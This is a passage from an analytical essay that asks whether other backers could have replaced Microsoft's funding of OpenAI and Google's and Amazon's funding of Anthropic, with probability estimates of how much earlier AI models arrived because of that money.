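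In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla, his car company. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused. Musk was therefore willing to back OpenAI, but only on terms it rejected, and the replaceability defence requires terms that OpenAI would have accepted. Still, OpenAI might have accepted Musk's terms if it had had no other source of money.

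By the end of the year Musk was much less likely to rescue OpenAI. In December, according to Quartz, he wrote that it had a zero per cent chance of mattering against rivals such as Google's DeepMind unless it changed drastically.

Musk had also stopped his donations of $5 million a quarter, which left OpenAI close to running out of money. Altman testified that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, when the laboratory needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could raise $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. OpenAI needed far less than that in 2019, and the fair comparison for that year is with Microsoft's $1 billion, but the $50 million was only a twentieth of even that amount.

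OpenAI next tried selling shares. Scott testified that he learned in 2018 that it was raising $500 million through a new company that limited investors' profits, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. The early investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI capped their profits at 100 times their investment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, later remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so hardly a constraint. The cap is therefore a poor explanation for investors staying away. Altman testified that the share offering kept the company going but raised far less than OpenAI wanted.

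Microsoft declined to expand its support for OpenAI in early 2018 and did not commit money until mid-2019. The period in between is the closest thing to a test of how OpenAI would have fared without Microsoft. OpenAI looked for other investors and, by Altman's account, did not find enough. The test is imperfect because OpenAI was known for AI that played video games in early 2018, but by 2019 it had a language model that could write convincing passages of text. A backer who said no in 2018 might have said yes a year later, as Microsoft did.

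Microsoft's 85% share of the partners' capital gives a rough idea of what everyone else contributed. If that share was based on the full $1 billion, the other investors had put in about $175 million, or roughly a third of the $500 million round that Scott heard about. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company had at one point supplied 98% of the capital. If that refers to the whole $13 billion, the others had put in only about $265 million in total. These figures slightly understate the interest in OpenAI, since some investors may have decided their money wasn't needed once Microsoft had arrived, but the $500 million round was open before then.

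### 2019: why Microsoft paid, and who else might have

Microsoft changed its mind mainly because of Google's lead, the subject of Scott's June 2019 email. In it, he admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI's and DeepMind's game-playing work. He took the field more seriously once he saw language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft needed about six months to train one of its own models because its infrastructure wasn't up to the task, and Scott judged the company to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning (Confino 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*).

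Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott argued that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. He also wanted an Azure customer that would push Microsoft's computers to the limit and show the company what it needed to build. Google already had such demanding work in its own laboratories. Hood expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, not from the capped profits.

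Microsoft's reasons for investing were quite specific to it. A substitute would have needed a similar combination of a cloud business that could profit from OpenAI's spending, a fear of falling behind in AI, and executives who believed in language models before there was a popular product. Google had the cloud business but was the company others feared falling behind. Amazon fits better, since its cloud business was ahead of Microsoft's and it later invested in Anthropic, but it is much harder to tell whether its executives believed in language models in 2019. At Microsoft that belief was recent and far from universal. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest, against Gates's preference.

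Whether OpenAI offered the 2019 deal to Amazon or Google is unclear. GeekWire's account of the documents mentions no approach to either company that year. The most direct claim about another offer comes from Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank. He told its shareholders in June 2025 that Altman had asked him for $10 billion before 2019 and that Son had agreed. According to Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says he's 'all in' on OpenAI* (2025), Son said Altman also talked to other potential investors and eventually chose Microsoft.

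If Son had made a firm offer, it would nearly settle the matter for 2019. OpenAI would have had ten times Microsoft's money and could have rented its computing from Amazon or Google. There are several reasons to doubt that the offer was firm:

- Altman's testimony that OpenAI could not raise enough money is hard to reconcile with his turning down $10 billion.
- SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in autumn 2024, and Son himself said that he regretted not investing earlier, according to BusinessWorld's *SoftBank aims to become leading 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider*.
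- SoftBank sold its stake of about 5% in Nvidia in 2019, which is a strange move for an investor convinced that AI was about to take off, although it may have had other reasons to sell.
- Son was addressing shareholders whose company had just committed about $32 billion to OpenAI, so he had an interest in presenting the bet as a long-held conviction.

However, Son conceded that SoftBank was smaller at the time and that Microsoft could offer engineers, supply chains and a famous brand. A lab might reasonably accept less money to get those. Most likely, Son said yes in conversation and he and Altman never negotiated terms, but this is a guess, since Altman's reported testimony does not cover their private exchange.

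### Nadella's "no one else was willing"

Nadella told the court on 11 May 2026 that he was proud Microsoft took the risk when "no one else was willing to sponsor" OpenAI, according to California Insider. Taken literally, this is false. Amazon supported OpenAI before Microsoft did, Musk paid for much of its early work, and Hoffman and Khosla Ventures invested before Microsoft's $1 billion. Nadella may have meant that nobody else would invest on Microsoft's scale in 2019. That fits Altman's testimony about the fundraising, but Son's claim is the main evidence against it.

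Amazon could have been a real rival for OpenAI's business in 2018 without being willing to invest in it in 2019. The older emails seem to contradict Nadella, because his own executives were afraid that Amazon would take OpenAI, but in 2017 and 2018 they were discussing cheap computing for a research project. A company that would give a laboratory discounted servers in return for publicity might still refuse to invest $1 billion in it.

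Nadella had obvious reasons to stress the risk. Microsoft was a defendant, and its stake in OpenAI was by then worth an estimated $135 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). A large profit looks better as the reward for a gamble that nobody else would take. Zander and Scott were writing privately to colleagues, long before the lawsuit, and had less reason to shape their words, so their emails are better evidence of what Microsoft believed. In both the emails and the testimony, though, Microsoft's executives could only guess what Amazon intended.

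### 2021 to 2023: rounds without a known rival

OpenAI seems to have been in a weak bargaining position when it negotiated Microsoft's second investment. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's team that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them a lot of money quickly. People with several bidders rarely write like this, although Altman may have been looking after a partner he depended on. The companies also kept the deal private, so other potential investors may not have known that OpenAI was raising money. GeekWire names no other bidder for the 2021 or 2023 round.

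OpenAI's exclusive contract with Azure also made it less attractive to Google and Amazon, which would have earned no cloud revenue from their investment. Investment funds don't sell cloud services, so they were more natural replacements for Microsoft's money.

Whether OpenAI could have replaced Microsoft in the $10 billion deal depends heavily on when Microsoft would have pulled out. The companies were already discussing the deal in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In April of that year Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. Microsoft had been IBM's small partner in the early PC business and later outgrew it. So Microsoft had already recognised how valuable OpenAI could become, but it had licensed OpenAI's technology and worked with its staff for years. An outsider in mid-2022 would have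 known much less.

By January 2023 any investor could see that OpenAI had a popular product. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and Altman told Nadella that the company had turned away 50 million people for lack of capacity. That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the company's total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures at the trial but said that the return could just as easily have been zero. An investor who expected half the return Smith projected would still have been interested. Google and Amazon both began investing in Anthropic that year, so both were willing in principle to fund a laboratory they didn't own.

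Microsoft also prepared to compete for OpenAI's staff. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft set up a subsidiary within a day for him and his colleagues, and calculated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion. When Altman asked about new directors, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

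### 2024 to 2026: investors in abundance

From autumn 2024, OpenAI's other backers are easy to identify because they were already investing in it. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that autumn from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Thrive Capital and SoftBank, which contributed $500 million, according to Mora, in *SoftBank Invested $500 Million in OpenAI After ChatGPT Comforted Its CEO*. Microsoft's reported $750 million was only about 11% of the round. TechCentral.ie reported that Apple had considered joining but dropped out at the last moment. OpenAI raised the money without Apple, but Apple's withdrawal shows that a company's interest doesn't guarantee its investment.

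In January 2025 SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. SoftBank was to provide most of the funding, according to Fortune's *AI and Trump 2.0 propel SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son* (2025). The following month Musk bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). In April OpenAI completed a $40 billion round that valued it at $300 billion. SoftBank's share was up to $30 billion, on top of an earlier $2.2 billion, according to its *It all began with a photo*.

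Amazon also returned, signing a seven-year contract in November 2025 to supply OpenAI with $38 billion of computing. By July 2026 it had reportedly completed its $50 billion investment. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was finalising commitments for a round that could raise $100 billion, with SoftBank expected to provide $30 billion. By June, according to The Next Web (2026), SoftBank's total had reached about $64.6 billion, roughly five times the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed. But the $13 billion understates Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, which Wetter put at more than $100 billion including data centres and hosting costs.

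Microsoft's advisers also valued OpenAI at much less than other investors did. During the restructuring talks of 2025, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. Each bank had reason to favor its client, but the deal that closed in October implied a value of $500 billion. If Microsoft had wanted to sell at its own adviser's price, it could easily have found buyers.

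Yet even in 2025, OpenAI's new investors were not entirely independent of Microsoft. SoftBank's promise of up to $30 billion would have fallen to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured in time, and the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft could therefore have held up much of the money that would have replaced its own. It didn't, and Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

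Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing in stages. Newsio dates the end of its exclusive supply to the start of 2025, while Infobae dates it to October 2025. These are probably separate steps, because GeekWire reports that in October Microsoft also gave up a right of first refusal over new computing contracts. Windows Central reports that in 2026 Microsoft considered suing over Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI, on the ground that it violated Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights. The April amendment then ended those rights.

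The later investors are also a poor guide to whether others would have funded OpenAI in 2019, because Microsoft's early investment helped create the company that SoftBank and Amazon later wanted to fund. OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and it earned that money with models trained on Microsoft's computers.

### How likely a substitute was at each date

The estimates below are judgements of the chance that, if Microsoft had declined, someone else would have provided support on a similar scale within about a year, on terms OpenAI would have accepted.

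| Date | Microsoft's part | Most likely substitutes | Chance of a comparable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Discounted computing | Amazon | About 90% |
| 2017 | Refused the Dota 2 request | Google | Google stepped in, perhaps on a smaller scale |
| July 2019 | $1 billion and a supercomputer | Amazon; less likely Google or SoftBank | A little under 50% |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Investment funds, with OpenAI still on Azure | Perhaps 60%, on thin evidence |
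| January 2023 | $10 billion | Investment funds; Google or Amazon if Microsoft released OpenAI from Azure | About 85% for the money, much lower for the computing |
| October 2024 onwards | A minority of new money | Nvidia, SoftBank, Amazon and others | Close to 100% for the money |

The 2019 figure matters most because the later deals all built on the 2019 deal. Suppose that Amazon and Google each had a 20% chance of making a comparable investment. The formula for the chance that at least one able company steps in then gives 36%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that Son's offer was firm, and that OpenAI would have had a 90% chance of getting its money if it was. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.36, or about 47%.

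The result depends heavily on the guess about Amazon and Google. At 10% each, the total falls to about 33%, and at 40% each it rises to about 69%. The higher figure is more plausible if Microsoft's fears in 2018 are a good guide to Amazon's intentions, and the lower one if OpenAI's failure to fill its own funding round deserves more weight. A document showing that Amazon had seen the 2019 terms, and how it responded, would do more to settle the matter than any further testimony from Microsoft or OpenAI.

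The estimate for January 2023 also depends on its date. If Microsoft had walked away in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would have been seeking $10 billion before ChatGPT launched, and the chance of raising it elsewhere would have been nearer 60%. A smaller round would still have been likely, and OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT and tried again. The 100 million people who signed up for ChatGPT that winter made Microsoft's offer easy to match, but by then the negotiations were well under way.

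## Whether Anthropic had other backers

Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's early capital, but Anthropic took money from two rival hyperscalers. Google's investment became public in February 2023, and Amazon made its first payment that September. Each looks like a substitute for the other, so the second premise seems more likely to hold for Google and Amazon than for Microsoft in 2019. It is also harder to check, because no lawsuit has made Anthropic's fundraising emails public. The evidence is mostly who invested and when, along with what the companies told regulators and a court.

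### 2021 to early 2023: from FTX to Google

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021. They had left OpenAI after disagreements over how the company funded its technology and released it through Microsoft, according to The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025). Microsoft was therefore an unlikely backer in Anthropic's early years, even apart from its partnership with OpenAI.

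Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. About $500 million of the 2022 money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. Anthropic kept the money but lost an investor willing to invest hundreds of millions of dollars at a time.

Google was already involved with Anthropic before FTX collapsed, so it was not simply filling the gap that FTX left. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), dates the first version of a side letter between Google and Anthropic to October 2022, the month before the collapse. The letter gives Google the right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

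In February 2023 Google announced a partnership with Anthropic that included cloud computing. Fortune (2023) cited a Financial Times report that Google had paid $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic, and a New York Times report that the deal could value the company at about $5 billion. The two reports don't quite match, since $300 million for 10% implies a value of $3 billion.

Anthropic could probably have raised $300 million elsewhere. ChatGPT had become very popular that winter, and Microsoft had just agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI. In May 2023 the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in Anthropic, which Google also joined. At the 2023 price of about $3 an hour, $300 million would have rented some 11,000 H100s for a year, nearly half the number OpenAI probably had at the start of that year. A venture fund could have paid for that, but it would have had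 more trouble getting Anthropic priority for chips in a year when other developers were waiting months for them.

### Late 2023 and 2024: two rivals at once

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, both as convertible notes, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Google promised up to $2 billion more in October 2023. The timing suggests that the two companies were reacting to each other, though neither has said so.

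Amazon and Google had similar reasons to want Anthropic as a customer, because a leading laboratory could show that their AI chips worked. Anthropic agreed to build future models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and it used Google's TPUs to answer users' requests.

Amazon was already funding Anthropic, so it could have replaced Google only by investing more than it did. It probably could have done so, since it committed another $4 billion in November 2024, but Anthropic might not have wanted the extra money. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's court filings describe efforts to avoid domination by any single technology giant. Its agreement with Google also capped Google's stake at 15%. If Google had withdrawn, Anthropic might have preferred to look for a third company before relying more on Amazon, though it might have given up that preference once money ran short.

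Investors without data centres supplied much less of the money in this period. By March 2025 Anthropic had raised more than $14.8 billion. If that figure includes everything Amazon had committed, Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $3 billion made up about three-quarters of it. Amazon's March payment alone was enough to cover most of Anthropic's 2024 operating loss, which was $2.98 billion according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

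These investors were probably willing to invest more than that share suggests. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, mostly to investment funds. The money went to FTX's creditors, but some of the buyers would presumably have bought new shares from Anthropic too. However, Anthropic's supply of computing already looked secure by then, and the buyers might have paid much less if neither Google nor Amazon had backed it.

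A cloud company that refuses to invest in a laboratory may still rent chips to it, so a fund could have replaced Google's or Amazon's investment more fully than it first appears. Both companies' supply agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive. Without a partnership, Anthropic would probably have paid more for computing and had less claim to scarce chips, but it need not have lost access to either company's data centres. The main obstacle to a purely financial substitute in late 2023 was therefore the amount of money needed. Venture investors had never put several billion dollars into a laboratory as young as Anthropic without a large technology company investing alongside them.

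### What the UK regulator found

In 2024 the CMA examined both partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers that it could investigate. Under UK law, the investor must gain at least "material influence" over the other company's policy. In addition, either the other company's UK turnover must exceed £70 million or the two together must account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK.

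The CMA concluded in November 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on the board, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The computing, distribution and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to seek Google's consent. The CMA also read many internal documents and found that most contact between the companies was technical.

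The regulator wrote that Anthropic appeared to have "structured its supply arrangements to prevent it becoming dependent on a sole supplier". It pointed to Anthropic's use of Amazon as its main cloud provider, its several sales channels and its continued fundraising from a range of investors.

This only indirectly supports the claim that Anthropic could have managed without Google. The regulator was asking whether Google could steer Anthropic's decisions, and a supplier without that power may still be very hard to replace. The regulator also redacted the percentages of computing that Anthropic bought from each company in 2023, so readers can't tell how large a gap Google would have left. Anthropic may also have depended on two suppliers together, even if it didn't depend on either one alone.

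The Amazon decision is less useful because the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It closed the case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. It did note that dependence on a supplier of computing can, in principle, create such influence.

### Anthropic's argument for keeping Google

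The most direct claims about what losing a funder would have done to Anthropic come from a US court case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed barring Google from owning, investing in or collaborating with companies that control where people search for information, including some AI companies. People familiar with the department's thinking told Bloomberg that the department meant the proposal to cover Anthropic, according to a copy of the report in The Edge Singapore.

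Anthropic asked to take part in the case in February 2025. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, it told the court that a "forced, expedited sale" of Google's shares in Anthropic could lower the company's market value and make it harder to raise capital. It also argued that the restrictions would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's Gemini. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to end the relationship.

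If this is right, Google was not easy to replace even in 2025, when Anthropic had many more admirers than in 2023. If another investor could easily take Google's place, OpenAI would get no windfall. Brown's statement is therefore evidence against the second premise from someone who knew Anthropic's finances.

Anthropic's statement is weak evidence, though. Anthropic was raising money at the time and wanted to protect its share price and a major investor. It had also agreed in 2023 to take another $750 million from Google in September 2025. And a forced sale differs from a refusal to invest. A forced sale would have put billions of dollars' worth of Google's Anthropic shares on the market at once, which Anthropic said could depress its value. If Google had declined to invest in 2023, it would have had no shares to sell.

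Investors still bought Anthropic shares after the Justice Department's proposal became public. Two months later, in January 2025, Anthropic was in talks to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation, according to THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025). The round closed in March at $61.5 billion. The investors may have expected the proposal to fail, so the price doesn't show what they would have paid if a sale had been certain.

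The Justice Department dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", based on evidence gathered for the remedies phase that it does not describe. The department asked instead for advance notice of future investments, because it still worried that Google would use its capital to influence AI companies. Google had argued that national security required it to keep its AI investments, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), so the department had at least one argument to consider besides Anthropic's warning.

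The department did not accept everything Anthropic said, and later that month it told the judge that Anthropic had only a "highly speculative and generalized hope" of more money from Google, which could not justify joining the case (summarised in MLex, *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says*, 2025). Mehta turned down Anthropic's request in April (Perlman, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*, 2025). Because the forced sale was no longer under consideration, the court never had to decide whether Anthropic could manage without Google. A year later Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, so the hope turned out to be well founded.

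Anthropic's position in this case is in tension with the UK review. Google and Anthropic stood to gain in London if Google looked like one investor among several, while Anthropic stood to gain in Washington if losing Google looked disastrous. Both accounts could be true, because an investor can be valuable without being in control. But the UK evidence is more reliable, even if it bears on a narrower question, because the CMA's conclusion also drew on internal documents, while the public claims of "grievous harm" came from a company asking a court for something.

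### 2025 and 2026: plenty of money, too few chips

By the end of 2025 Anthropic had plenty of investors. That November Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion, and by December Anthropic was in talks over a round that could value it at more than $300 billion, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. Microsoft had seemed an unlikely backer in 2021 but was now both an investor and a supplier.

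Funds could now do what they could not do in 2023 because Anthropic's value has risen. Selling 5% of a company raises $250 million if the company is valued at $5 billion, and about $48 billion if it is valued at $965 billion. Anthropic reached the higher value in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion in a single round, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

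Investors without data centres could by then have paid for Anthropic's computing at market prices. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025 and ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. If market prices had been 50% higher than what its partners charged, the bill would have been about $11 billion, and the cash would still have covered nearly two years at that scale. In October 2026 Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total fundraising at $141 billion, of which it still had $131 billion, and wrote that its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. A company in that position hardly needed Google's April promise of up to $40 billion to survive.

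Computing capacity was harder to find. Amodei told developers in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but that in early 2026 they were growing at a rate of 80 times a year. Customers were complaining about limits on their use of Claude, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX then agreed to supply Anthropic with all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data center within the month.

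Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the clearest case of it buying computing from a company that was not one of its main investors. The price was $1.25 billion a month after a cheaper first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. By October the companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A laboratory with enough money could find a new supplier quickly, even in a shortage.

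But the first SpaceX delivery was small beside Anthropic's other supply. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing. By early 2026, its total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion and covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Colossus 1 added a little over 0.3 gigawatts, so Anthropic would have needed more than ten such deals to replace that much capacity.

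Google and Amazon also bring customers, which an investment fund can't. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about 16 cents on each dollar of sales they handled in 2025. That fee gives a cloud company a reason to resell Claude even if it owns no shares in Anthropic, so Google and Amazon might have done so without investing.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". The warning is plausible because Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it, although companies list risks generously in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits.

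### Replacing one funder and replacing both

The estimates below are judgements, made by the same rule as those for OpenAI. The figures for late 2023 matter most because the sums were large and Anthropic was still losing a lot of money.

| Date | Support from Google and Amazon | Chance of a substitute if one had declined | Chance if both had declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google: $300 million and cloud computing | About 90% | About 75% |
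| Late 2023 | Amazon: up to $4 billion; Google: up to $2 billion more | About 80% | About 35% |
| November 2024 | Amazon: a further $4 billion | About 85% | About 50% |
| 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars and most of Anthropic's computing | Close to 100% for the money, perhaps 40% for the computing | Close to 100% for the money, under 10% for the computing |

The late 2023 row is based on two guesses, a 70% chance that the remaining hyperscaler would have covered the gap and a 35% chance that some mix of venture funds, Nvidia, Oracle and perhaps Microsoft would have. If the two are independent, the chance that someone would have replaced Google alone, or Amazon alone, is 1 − 0.3 × 0.65, or about 80%. If both had declined, the chance of replacing them would have been 35%.

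So a refusal by Google or Amazon alone would have lowered Anthropic's chance of finding the money by about 20 percentage points, while a refusal by both would have lowered it by 65. The joint effect is more than the sum of the separate ones because each company was the other's best substitute. Each can argue that the other would have replaced its money, but far fewer firms could have replaced both.

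It is again doubtful that Amazon and Google decided independently. If Amazon's payment in September 2023 prompted Google's promise in October, Google might otherwise have offered less. If the chance that the remaining hyperscaler would have filled the gap is 40% rather than 70%, the chance of replacing one of them falls to about 61%. The chance of replacing both does not change.

On these numbers, Google and Amazon were each easier to replace in 2023 than Microsoft was in 2019, when the chance of a comparable substitute was a little under half. Much of the difference comes from timing, since by 2023 ChatGPT had shown investors what an AI laboratory could be worth. A fairer comparison is with Microsoft's $10 billion deal in January 2023. OpenAI could probably have found that money elsewhere too, but its exclusive contract with Azure would have made it much harder to move its computing to another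 cloud. Anthropic had no exclusive contract with either of its suppliers, so a new funder could have paid for computing from any cloud company with spare chips.

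## What a different funder would have changed

A substitute for Microsoft, Google or Amazon might have paid a year later, given less money or wanted something different in return. Replacement is therefore a matter of degree, and so is how far the defence's third premise holds, that the result would have been much the same.

The formula for counterfactual impact becomes simpler if the harm without any funder is set to zero. Let *H* be the harm that the funding adds to that baseline. Let *h* be the part of *H* that a substitute would not have caused, because the actual funder's help came earlier, was larger or carried worse conditions. If *p* is the chance of a substitute, then

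expected difference = (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *h*.

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and a substitute would have done nine-tenths of the harm, so that *h* is 0.1*H*. The expected difference is then 0.2*H* + 0.08*H*, or 0.28*H*. The actual funder's decision still accounts for more than a quarter of the harm in expectation, even with an 80% chance that a near-equal would have replaced it. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. A negative *h* means that the substitute would have done more harm than the actual funder.

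| Chance of a substitute (*p*) | *h* = −0.2*H* | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1*H* | *h* = 0.3*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40*H* | 0.50*H* | 0.55*H* | 0.65*H* |
| 0.8 | 0.04*H* | 0.20*H* | 0.28*H* | 0.44*H* |
| 0.9 | −0.08*H* | 0.10*H* | 0.19*H* | 0.37*H* |
| 1.0 | −0.20*H* | 0 | 0.10*H* | 0.30*H* |

The two inputs, *p* and *h*, depend on each other. A backer with $200 million for OpenAI in 2019 was easier to find than one with $1 billion, but would have left a larger gap. A loose definition of a substitute therefore raises both *p* and *h*. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic count only support on a similar scale, so "no substitute" includes cases in which the laboratory would have found some money, but much less.

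### A refusal in 2019

The same formula works with months of delay in place of harm. Applying it to July 2019, when the chance of a comparable substitute was a little under half, requires guessing how long the delay would have been with another backer and without one.

Microsoft could start quickly. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn 2023) reports that the company was already building a large cluster of AI chips for its own work on language models, which was just what OpenAI needed. Amazon or Google would have had to agree on terms first and then perhaps build a cluster from scratch. A plausible guess is that this would have taken six months longer.

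Without any large backer, OpenAI would have had to operate on less money. Kahn describes internal documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. The $50 million that Altman and Brockman had raised from donors would have covered about five weeks of that year's projected loss. Costs in 2019 were much lower, so OpenAI could probably have carried on as a smaller laboratory until its own results, or somebody else's, attracted a large investor. My guess is that this would have taken two years. OpenAI might also have closed or gone back to Musk.

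With a 47% chance of a substitute, the expected delay is 0.53 × 24 + 0.47 × 6, or about 16 months. A 69% chance lowers it to about 12 months, and a 33% chance raises it to about 18. The guess of a two-year delay without a substitute matters more, since cutting it to one year lowers the expected delay to about nine months.

The field as a whole would have lost less time than OpenAI. The best evidence is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published ten months after Microsoft's first investment. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He averaged three figures. The general trend in training compute put GPT-3 about 25 months early, a version that allowed for the largest models running ahead of the trend put it two months early, and a remark by one researcher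 put it 12 months early. Cottier writes that his interval should probably be wider.

He thinks GPT-3 arrived early most likely because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than its rivals, especially Google. His best guess is that GPT-3 then sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months, but he says he is very uncertain about this. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, and a researcher there told him that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

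By December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. In May 2022, Meta released a model as good as GPT-3 that others could download. The main obstacle for most developers was computing power, but for DeepMind and Google it seems to have been not yet seeing how useful such models were.

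If a lack of money had stopped OpenAI from training GPT-3 in 2020, its strongest rivals would still have had the means to build a comparable model, though not GPT-3's example to follow. One would probably have appeared six months to a year later. That range is a judgement based on Cottier's guesses, and it applies to one model. This delay is the more relevant figure for critics who say the money sped up a dangerous technology, because their complaint concerns the whole field.

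### A refusal in 2023

By January 2023 ChatGPT was public and testers had GPT-4, so a refusal by Microsoft to invest that month could not have delayed either by much. Kahn reports that investors also heavily oversubscribed a sale of shares held by OpenAI's executives, employees and founders, even though Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.

The chance of replacing Microsoft's money was then about 85%. If finding a substitute would have delayed OpenAI by three months, and failing to find one would have delayed it by a year, the expected delay is about four months. The three-month and one-year figures are guesses.

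Replacing the computing power would have taken longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a cluster of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips in Iowa. During 2023, Microsoft finished the first building of a larger site in Arizona, which used the newer H100 chips. A new supplier would have had to match the Iowa site while already building something like the Arizona one. If Microsoft had withdrawn its data centres along with its money, the models after GPT-4 could easily have come more than a year late. But Microsoft had little reason to turn away a customer with an exclusive contract.

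ChatGPT changed the behaviour of at least one rival. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back for fear of damaging its reputation. Kahn cites a New York Times report that Google's executives declared a "red alert", planned 20 new AI products and decided to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Prakash (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had forced Google to rush its own chatbot to market. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said Google would otherwise have launched one "maybe a few months down the line", though he had an interest in making the gap sound small.

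On this evidence, ChatGPT brought forward Google's release by months and made the company less cautious. It may have had a much larger effect on companies' spending on training, but none of these accounts measures that.

ChatGPT's release also depended on decisions inside OpenAI that had little to do with its funder. Early testers did not like the chatbot, and the company turned to building expert bots for particular professions. When that ran into trouble, it released ChatGPT to the public almost as a last resort, by Brockman's account. With a different funder in 2019, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT sooner or not at all, which makes any single figure for *h* less reliable.

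### What the funders asked for

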